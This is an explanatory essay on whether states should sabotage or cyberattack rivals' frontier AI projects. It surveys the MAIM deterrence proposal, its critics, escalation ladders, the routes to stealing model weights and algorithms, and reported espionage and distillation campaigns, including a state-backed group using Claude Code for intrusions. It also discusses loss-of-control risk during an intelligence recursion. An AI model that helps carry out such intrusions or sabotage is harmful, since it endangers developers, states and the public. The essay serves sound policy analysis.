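# Should states use cyberattacks or sabotage against rivals' AI development?

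## What attacking a rival's AI development means, and why states consider it

Attacking a rival's AI development means using hacking, insiders or physical force to damage or delay another country's work on its most advanced AI systems. The idea comes from national security strategy, and most of the writing on it concerns the United States and China. Some strategists want states to threaten such attacks or carry them out quietly. Others think a state gains more by making its own projects hard to damage, agreeing on limits with its rivals, or sharing the technology openly. All of them are trying to work out what a government should do when it believes another is close to building a system that would leave everyone else at its mercy.

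### How developers build a frontier model, and what a rival could reach

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, lists three main inputs to such a model: computing power (compute), data and algorithms.

Compute comes from specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Developers install tens of thousands of them in data centres, which need a lot of electricity, and water for cooling. Help Net Security reported estimates from researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The researchers put the Indiana site of Amazon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, at the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end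 processors and 751 megawatts of power. A Texas site of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Oracle draws about 295 megawatts.

In a training run, chips process a vast amount of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model answers well. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, so they can restart from the last good copy after a fault. A power cut in the tenth week need not erase all ten weeks of work. Further rounds of training, usually less expensive, then turn the raw model into a usable product. The result is a set of files containing the final weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware.

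The algorithms are the least tangible part. They include what researchers know about getting more from the same chips and data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that such knowledge halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This knowledge is in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak in an overheard phone call, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

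A rival could reach each of these parts by different routes. Data centres are the easiest to find, since they stand at known addresses and depend on outside power and water, but damaging one takes force or an intrusion into its systems. Chips pass through many suppliers before a training run begins, and each supplier is a possible way in. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, although a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some are still on researchers' laptops. An earlier RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues found 38 distinct ways thieves might get at weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, a co-author's company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes to the algorithms. The twenty specialists they consulted rated human spying and staff lapses as highly feasible for every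 class of attacker, including the least capable.

Those ratings concern theft. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (who can read something) from integrity (whether anyone has altered it) and availability (whether it works when needed). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal almost entirely with confidentiality, whereas a saboteur attacks integrity or availability. Their findings offer some evidence about sabotage, since an employee who can copy a training recipe may well be able to alter it too, but a high rating for spying does not by itself justify a high rating for sabotage.

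The benefit of theft also depends on what the thief takes. Someone who steals a model's weights gains its capabilities immediately, without doing any research. Stolen algorithms can help a thief build several generations of models, but only if he already has the chips, data and engineers to use them.

### Five ways to act against a rival's project

Writers use the word "attack" for very different actions. Anthropic applies it to mass querying of its chatbot. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that did most to start the present debate, applies it to missile strikes on data centres. Five kinds of action need separate names because they affect the victim differently.

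| Action | What the acting side does | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Secretly copies weights, code, plans or messages | Secrecy, and perhaps its lead |
| Distillation | Trains its own model on the answers of the victim's model | Part of its lead |
| Trade restriction | Openly refuses to sell chips, tools or access | Future supply, but nothing it already owns |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly damages, degrades or delays the project | Time, money or quality, perhaps without learning why |
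| Overt attack | Visibly disables the project, by hacking or by force | Facilities and time, possibly lives |

Espionage may be digital (cyber espionage) or human, and in either form it leaves the project running.

Distillation is an ordinary technique that people can abuse. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic explains in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Its later document, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorisation. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that definition, but the definition is usable. Illicit distillation is wrong because it is done without permission and usually involves fraud.

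States impose trade restrictions openly, under their own laws. Chip export controls are the best-known example, but governments can also restrict models. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed strict limits on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because it feared China would use them against American interests, and that Anthropic switched off public access to both worldwide. By September, Fable was generally available again.

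Covert sabotage differs from overt attack in visibility, and a digital operation can be either. Hendrycks and colleagues describe hackers quietly degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, and compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. A cyberattack that shuts down the power plant beside a data centre is overt, because everyone can see that something has happened. A kinetic attack, such as a missile or drone strike, is overt by nature, even if the attacker denies it.

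Some real cases are hard to classify as either espionage or sabotage. Stealing a model's weights looks like espionage, because the owner still has the model and can go on training the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless place stolen weights above the threshold of covert sabotage in their example of an escalation ladder (an ordered list of increasingly severe actions), on the same rung as attacks that degrade training. This placement is understandable, because if the owner's advantage lay in being the only one with the model, theft ends that advantage, while a spoiled training run might not.

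Even so, sabotage and theft of weights are worth distinguishing because successful sabotage temporarily reduces the number of powerful systems, while theft lets more people run the same one. A government that fears being outmatched might welcome either result, but one that fears an uncontrollable system should welcome only sabotage, since theft lets someone else run that system too. Theft of weights therefore belongs under espionage, though it can harm a state more than a minor act of sabotage would.

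Blocking chip sales breaks nothing, yet its purpose may be to delay the rival, and it may do so for longer than any hack. It differs from sabotage because the seller withholds something the buyer does not yet own, whereas a saboteur interferes with something the victim already has. By this test, a seller who delivers chips secretly altered to fail is committing sabotage, even though the chips arrived through trade. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips that switch off when smugglers carry them across a forbidden border. That remains a trade restriction as long as buyers know the condition when they buy.

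A spy inside a developer's network and a saboteur preparing to damage it can look exactly alike until the damage begins. Hendrycks and colleagues describe espionage as the first step towards sabotage, because an attacker has to know what to target. The definitions work well enough for finished acts, but a victim that has just discovered an intruder has to guess whether the intruder is spying or preparing sabotage.

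### Preventive or pre-emptive attack, denial or punishment

Strategists also distinguish pre-emptive attacks, which respond to an enemy attack that seems about to begin, from preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from becoming stronger when no attack is imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two preventive attacks proposed early in the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, otherwise close to a pacifist, suggested nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

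Sabotage of an AI project would almost always be preventive, because training a model is not an attack. The distinction is awkward when a rival is about to start an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the AI research themselves and each generation builds the next. A neighbouring state that expected this process to run out of control within weeks would face an imminent danger without an aggressor. Sabotage would still be preventive under the definitions just given, because the rival plans no attack, but the neighbour's leaders would surely be tempted to call it pre-emptive, which sounds more like self-defence.

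States can also discourage an action instead of physically stopping it, either by making it likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening harm beyond the failure itself (deterrence by punishment). Both sides of a dispute over AI can use both methods. A state that fears a rival's project can threaten to ruin it (denial) or to hit something unrelated that the rival values (punishment). Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. MAIM relies mostly on denial, though it leaves room for punishment.

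The state that owns the project has the same choice between denial and punishment. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller writes that the owner can harden and conceal its facilities so that attacks look futile, or it can threaten to retaliate. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most useful tasks at least as well as people can.) Mueller adds that the owner can give rivals positive inducements to leave the project alone, such as being open about it or offering to share its benefits. He also argues that a threat to retaliate is unlikely to deter an attacker that expects nobody will be able to identify it.

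### Why AI raises the question

Some strategists expect AI to determine which states are powerful, so states consider sabotaging rivals' AI development even though they do not normally consider sabotaging each other's software industries.

Part of that expectation is economic. If AI systems can do the work of skilled employees, a country with more chips in effect has more workers, and Hendrycks and colleagues predict that access to chips may come to define national power. They also argue that AI could give a state either of two military advantages. The first would let it subdue other states without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's infrastructure in a single attack. The second, which they call a "strategic monopoly", would leave rivals unprotected by their nuclear weapons, because the state's AI could find every hidden submarine and mobile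 missile launcher or shoot down any missiles fired in retaliation.

The lead might also widen, because AI could speed up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which in theory equals the labour of a million researchers. Even if research went only ten times faster than today, they note, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A state that reached the same point six months late would then be about five years behind, measured at the old pace. If leaders believe this arithmetic, they have a classic motive for preventive attack, because each month of waiting makes a later response less likely to matter.

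The arithmetic assumes that the speed-up lasts and that the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. At least the second assumption may not hold. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the most valuable ideas are often among the easiest to leak, and leaks help rivals advance too.

States might also attack a rival's project because they fear an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that if people start a full-speed intelligence recursion with present safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default", and that the damage would spread beyond the country responsible. They also expect racing states to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. In an AI race, they warn, officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage to avoid falling behind. This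 fear can justify stopping a friendly or well-meaning project as readily as a hostile one, and it also counts against a state's own project.

Experts dispute much of this. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. An attacker could never test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and a defender could respond with decoys, random movement and other ways of delivering its weapons. Even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would harm a nuclear power but not threaten its survival, and the strongest motive for preventive attack becomes much weaker. His argument is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons, and it does not address the fear of losing control of AI.

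Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. A disarming strike may be technically unrealistic, but the fear that a rival is about to become capable of one could still move a government to act first. The contributors disagree about what would calm that fear. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period when nobody knows how far anyone else has got, and she suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Both views help explain how a government might persuade itself to attack, though neither shows that attacking would be a good idea.

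### The public record to December 2026

The publicly reported actions against AI developers and their governments have been spying and copying. Much of the evidence comes from the victims, and the accused deny some of the accusations.

The best-known espionage case before 2026 began in mid-September 2025. Anthropic said that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including major technology firms and government agencies. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. Fox Business, in *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, noted that independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution and quoted a Chinese embassy spokesman who called it "unfounded speculation". Outside experts asked which companies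 the hackers had targeted. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the targets included a rival AI developer.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that researchers link to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Among other things, it stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart to learn how it worked. This is a clear example of state-linked spying on military AI, though a drone's vision system is very different from a frontier model.

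In late 2026 intruders took data from a system that the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies use to analyse openly available material. Officials said that no classified information was lost, as TechRadar reported in *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. By early December US officials had told the New York Times that China-linked hackers were most likely behind a string of breaches, some of them in sensitive networks that the FBI and CIA use. According to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, which relayed that reporting, it was unclear how serious the breaches were or whether they differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier years. President Trump shrugged them off, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us." His remark shows that governments consider espionage ordinary, even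 against their most secret agencies, whereas few leaders would speak so lightly of sabotage.

The record on distillation is more recent and includes more figures. Anthropic first publicly accused Chinese laboratories in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of the company's terms of service. In covering the complaint, Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic itself had paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle with authors who accused it of downloading pirated books in bulk to train its models.

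In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models. Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges from 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Kundu adds that Anthropic alleged that the Chinese government was complicit.

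The September report raised the count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges and named seven laboratories in all. Anthropic gives totals for five of them, but the periods vary widely in length, so the table adds a daily average, which is each total divided by the number of days.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
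| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but during its two weeks of activity it queried Claude at about half Alibaba's average rate. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, a figure Reuters also reported in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The June and September counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

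These figures and attributions all come from Anthropic, which makes the attributions "with high confidence". The figures measure the volume of exchanges, not how much ability the imitators gained from Claude. On that question, Anthropic offers only its own finding that fewer exchanges than these can bring significant gains. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, which is a reason for caution but hardly a reason to dismiss such a detailed account. The September findings also leave open whether the Chinese state was involved in the campaigns, because they trace the activity to companies, which have enough commercial reason of their own to copy a better product.

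The copying also had a downside for the copiers. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. This gave Anthropic, an American company, surveillance data from a user it judged to be linked to the Chinese military, and live credentials for a Russian government database.

No state appears, in the public accounts consulted, to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project to slow it. The nearest case is Iran's targeting of Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, which Help Net Security links to regional outages but not to any setback for a frontier model. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that no state has done this overtly, because a fire or outage at a large data centre would be hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence against covert sabotage. Training runs often go wrong for innocent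 reasons, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and a developer whose new model disappoints may never learn that sabotage was the cause.

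## The case for threatening sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to start sabotaging each other's most ambitious AI projects, or at least threatening to, and they think the threat could keep the peace. When they published their proposal, MAIM, in March 2025, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation; Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models. They forecast that no government will manage to build superintelligence alone, because others will stop it, and they advise governments to keep it that way for some years, until states can agree on limits that each can check.

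### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival.
2. A state that lost control of a superintelligence would threaten their survival too.
3. Rivals can disrupt such a project more easily than its owner can protect it.
4. Rivals will therefore disrupt it before it succeeds.
5. Governments that foresee this will not make the attempt.

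Hendrycks and colleagues think a government that builds superintelligence puts its rivals in mortal danger whether or not it keeps control of the system, so the rivals need not predict which will happen before they act. They say little about the possibility that the government keeps control and the system is very useful but not overwhelmingly powerful. Much of the criticism of MAIM is, in effect, that this will probably happen.

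Hendrycks later defended the proposal with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Their argument rests less on any particular superweapon than on how fast a state with superhuman scientists could keep inventing new ones. They doubt that promises would help, and say that American assurances of peaceful intent would not comfort Russia. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the original three authors expect Vladimir Putin to threaten sabotage because Russia has little chance of getting the technology first.

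The second premise concerns an intelligence recursion, during which people would check little of the AI systems' work. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is both the most likely route to a decisive lead and a likely way to lose control of the AI. Even the developer's allies would have reason to be alarmed by a recursion, because an uncontrolled system could harm them too.

They support the third premise by arguing that frontier projects are large targets, needing billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too big and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most developers is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would slow it down while its competitors carried on.

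In the last two steps, vulnerability becomes a deterrent because a government that expects rivals to ruin its project has less reason to start it. This is called deterrence by denial.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage by insiders or hackers. Next are overt cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's power or cooling. Above these are kinetic attacks on data centres, such as missile strikes, which they consider probably unnecessary. At the top are broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things its rival values that have nothing to do with AI.

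*Refining MAIM*, a 2025 critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two benefits of escalating gradually. The AI project's owner gets a chance to back down at each step, and the saboteur finds out whether mild measures are enough. MIRI is a US research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence.

The top rung adds punishment to denial. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, writes that the upper rungs might include assassinating leading researchers and, at the extreme, using nuclear weapons. He thinks each step up is much less likely than the one before, but a phrase like "broader hostilities" can cover all of them.

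### Keeping the standoff stable

MAIM needs maintenance, because the conditions that make sabotage possible could disappear, and because frightened governments make mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states discuss the escalation ladder with each other beforehand. A government that knows roughly how its rival will respond to particular actions is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The paper also recommends that states improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that leaders who feel they must act have a milder option than a missile strike.

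Developers should build large data centres far from cities, much as nuclear powers placed missile silos in thinly populated areas. An attack would then kill fewer people, and the victim's government would face less pressure to retaliate. States should also avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that rivals see no way to disrupt them by limited means. This would deliberately leave a very expensive asset exposed, but the reasoning is that rivals without a limited option may choose a more severe attack.

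Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre that runs AI services for customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might do some of the inspecting. They would examine code on site and report only whether the developer was keeping to the agreed limits, so that neither side had to reveal its secrets. If governments also tracked AI chips, they would know where large amounts of computing power were, and could keep it away from smugglers, terrorists and regimes that threats might not restrain.

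Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fear of sabotage would persuade governments to accept such inspections, which they would otherwise have little reason to allow. That is plausible, but a threatened government might also hide its work more carefully. MIRI considers this reasoning circular, because a state needs some knowledge of its rival's progress before it can make a well-targeted threat.

### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

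The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. The two work quite differently. Under MAD, a state waits until its enemy attacks and then retaliates with weapons that have survived. Under MAIM, a state attacks first, while the rival is still building the thing it fears. (Its proponents call this pre-emption, although by the definitions used earlier it is usually preventive attack.)

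*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an early critique by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, centres on this difference. It lists seven conditions that made nuclear retaliation a reliable threat and finds that AI reproduces none of them clearly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard for MAIM because it does not depend on retaliation. Their reply addresses some of the seven conditions but not others, as the last column of the table shows.

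| Condition behind nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Does a threat to strike first need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing, because progress is gradual | Yes, at least roughly |
| Visible warning of the danger | Doubtful, because projects may be hidden or hard to judge | Yes |
| A known attacker | Doubtful, because attackers can disguise themselves | Not to spoil a project, but yes to send a warning |
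| Forces that survive a first strike | Uncertain | No, unless the rival's AI can already block the sabotage |
| Near-certain success | Uncertain | Yes, if the prize is large |
| Weapons that stay under control | AI might not | No; this danger is part of the case for MAIM |
| Shared understanding of the rules | Missing so far | Yes |

The third row shows a difficulty for MAIM's defenders. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the fear of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace the saboteur, and that early, mild attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage can ruin a training run, but a developer that blames a software fault learns nothing about anyone's red lines. It is therefore hard for one attack on the lower rungs of the ladder to be both deniable and a clear warning.

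Deterrence also depends on visible warning of a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this progress is harder to monitor reliably than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because nuclear peace rested on both sides knowing that a first strike would be futile, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the contrast and call the nuclear parallel a teaching aid. But if MAIM works differently from MAD, the long record of nuclear peace is not evidence that MAIM would work. Their closer comparison is American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but there the threat alone was not enough, and the attacks took place. Iran was also far weaker than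 its attackers and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Could superintelligence overcome nuclear weapons?

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues is the most careful challenge to the first premise. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Economic size therefore matters much less to a nuclear state's safety than it did before these weapons existed. North Korea has under half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States.

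Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. Superior AI might make a state much stronger, but that state would not necessarily care more about China's independence than China does.

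To escape this, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that AI could provide either. A disarming strike would need many thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and the attacker could not rehearse it realistically. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would work only about 37 per cent of the time. An attacker could build in some redundancy but would still be guessing at the odds.

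Defenders could also adapt. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Fearon notes, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into large inland lakes. They could also separate their command systems more strictly from outside networks. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing new means of delivery, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon admits that his argument would fail against an AI that could control the minds of leaders and officers. But he thinks that if people may credit AI with any ability they can imagine, they can no longer discuss policy sensibly, and the only rational course would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once.

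His case is strong against the claim that superintelligence would let one nuclear power conquer another, but it does not cover everything a government might mean by survival. North Korea is secure but poor and isolated, and China's leaders would hardly consider that a success. For this reason, Delaney uses a broader version of the premise, in which China is disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if the country ceases to be a great power. China could lose its great-power status without being invaded.

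Fearon accepts that AI might improve a state's chances in a first strike if it attacked before its enemy had adapted, and that how fast the enemy adapted would depend on politics and organisation. A recursion that compressed a decade of research into a year would increase the attacker's lead. But the attacker would still have to build and deploy the new weapons, and Fearon stresses that factories, training and bureaucracy take time. His argument does not challenge the second premise, so someone who accepts it could still favour sabotage to prevent a loss of control.

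### Could one state get far enough ahead?

Even if superintelligence could overturn the balance of power, a state would need a large lead to use it that way. Wildeford and Delaney give reasons to doubt that any state will get one. AI progress from 2022 to 2025 was steady enough for others to keep up, and they put China only about six months behind the United States. China might also be able to steal a leading American model and stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind.

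Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. This answers the first doubt, because past steadiness does not guarantee future steadiness. They add that most frontier companies are planning for recursion, and that governments cannot base their security on the hope that all of these companies are wrong. The companies' plans are a fair reason for governments to prepare, but they are weaker evidence that recursion will succeed.

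The possibility of theft is harder for MAIM's proponents to dismiss, because it brings two of their premises into conflict. MAIM relies on developers' security being poor, which makes sabotage feasible. But if rivals can get into a project that easily, they can probably copy its results too, and then nobody has sole possession of superintelligence for long. Good security would protect the lead, but it would also make sabotage harder. Delaney offers the best answer, which is that a state with fewer chips might fall behind even with a stolen copy of the same model, because it could run fewer copies and train successors more slowly. On that view, MAIM's first premise holds only for rivals that are badly short of computing power.

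Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden leap. He expects uneven progress through many small advances, and points out that discoveries need testing and products need manufacturing before they change the balance of power. If he is right, no state will face a single moment when it must either attack a rival's AI program or submit to that rival.

### Would states carry out the threat?

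The fourth premise is that frightened states will act. Wildeford and Delaney see several obstacles to this. Governments regard training AI models as normal business and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous, so these attitudes would have to change a lot. Leaders would also have to be very confident that a rival was about to dominate them, when even specialists disagree about what advanced AI will do.

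Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers need little encouragement, since their job is already to collect information about a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it. They also expect attitudes to shift as officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

This argument is convincing for the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder, where the public record already shows plenty of espionage. It is much less convincing for the higher rungs. An officer can prepare a cyberattack as part of her ordinary duties, but only political leaders can decide to launch one that might start a war. Attitudes can change, but that isn't evidence that they will change in time.

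China's leaders may also see the contest differently from how American strategists imagine it. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that they might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use themselves. In that case, sabotage would destroy research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private American company. Mazarr says most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model. These judgements concern a secretive government and could quickly become outdated, but they count against assuming that China would resort to sabotage.

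A state considering sabotage must also fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy as evidence that vague threats can deter, since nobody knows exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response and nobody has wanted to find out. They may well be right, but a threat that deters cyberattacks on American infrastructure should also deter cyberattacks on American data centres, and MAIM requires other states to threaten those attacks.

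### Self-defence or coercion

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is doing the coercing, and a rival that threatens to stop it is trying to preserve a balance.

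The reply is overstated, because threatening force to change another government's behaviour is coercion even when there are good reasons for it. Those reasons may justify the coercion, and many people would accept them if a rival really were about to seize lasting control over everyone else. But under MAIM, the state that feels threatened decides for itself whether a project is a bid for dominance, and it may be wrong. Self-defence also fits the second premise poorly, since a government about to lose control of its AI by accident is not attacking anyone.

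Brundage, in the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, allows for threats of force in extreme cases, but he has in mind a coalition of states enforcing well-defined safety standards against a state that has broken them. He contrasts this with pre-emptive strikes, which become more likely without such standards. The self-defence reply would be much stronger for such a coalition than for a single government acting on its own intelligence reports.

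A state finds it harder to give in to a threat it considers illegitimate. Wildeford and Delaney warn that American politicians might portray any deal made under Chinese threats as surrender to blackmail, even if the deal were good for the United States.

### Would the threat change a rival's mind?

Rehman and colleagues also argue that even a credible threat may fail. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or ignores the threat and suffers sabotage. Since the losses are about the same, it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Mueller makes a more general point about attackers in his later chapter, that even a tiny chance of success can make an attempt worthwhile when the attacker loses very little by trying.

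A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let *g* be what a state would gain by succeeding, compared with holding back. Let *d* be how much worse off it would be if it tried and rivals sabotaged it, again compared with holding back. If sabotage works with probability *p*, racing pays on average whenever

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *d*.

If *d* is close to zero, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is almost certain to work. If the prize is worth ten times the damage, sabotage must succeed more than about 91 per cent of the time before racing stops being worthwhile. If the prize is worth a hundred times the damage, the threshold rises to about 99 per cent.

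Hendrycks and Khoja's advice to tie threats to particularly dangerous methods, above all recursion, partly answers the objection of Rehman and colleagues. A government that gave up recursion could keep its ordinary AI industry, including the income and military uses. A government that went ahead would risk losing data centres it could otherwise have kept. Obeying a narrow threat therefore does a government much less harm than losing its whole programme, so *d* need not be close to zero, and to that extent the objection fails.

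The size of *g* still weakens the threat. In MAIM's first premise, the prize is lasting dominance over every rival, and the greater the prize, the more willing a state should be to gamble for it. MIRI makes this criticism and doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, which would keep *p* low. It also acknowledges that governments often avoid gambles that look good on average, especially if losing might mean war. The threat may therefore restrain a cautious government, but it is less likely to restrain an ambitious or desperate one.

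Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a rival determined to keep racing. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. And if it fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions and could consider what to do next.

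The first two benefits are real, though nobody has measured them, but the third is doubtful. A developer has many innocent reasons to improve its security, such as protecting itself from thieves and other criminals, and a government that has just received a threat of sabotage would be foolish not to protect itself. If rivals treat its precautions as proof of aggression, they will be relying on evidence that the threat itself produced. The reply also sets a much lower standard for success. A policy that merely slows a rival might be worth having, but only if the benefit justifies the risk of war, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not try to compare the two.

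Proponents of MAIM argue that much of the risk of conflict comes from the race itself, since frightened states might attack each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are right, and the point answers critics who write as though the proposal created the danger. But it doesn't address Mazarr's worry that an open doctrine of sabotage would keep both sides permanently ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence.

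### The odds, and what a government should want

Delaney has estimated the odds of this forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will set American work back by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three will happen.

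| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 0.30 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a long delay | 0.70 × 0.40 | 28% |
| China causes a long delay and the US backs down | 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 | 25% |
| China causes a long delay and the US does not back down | 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40 | 17% |

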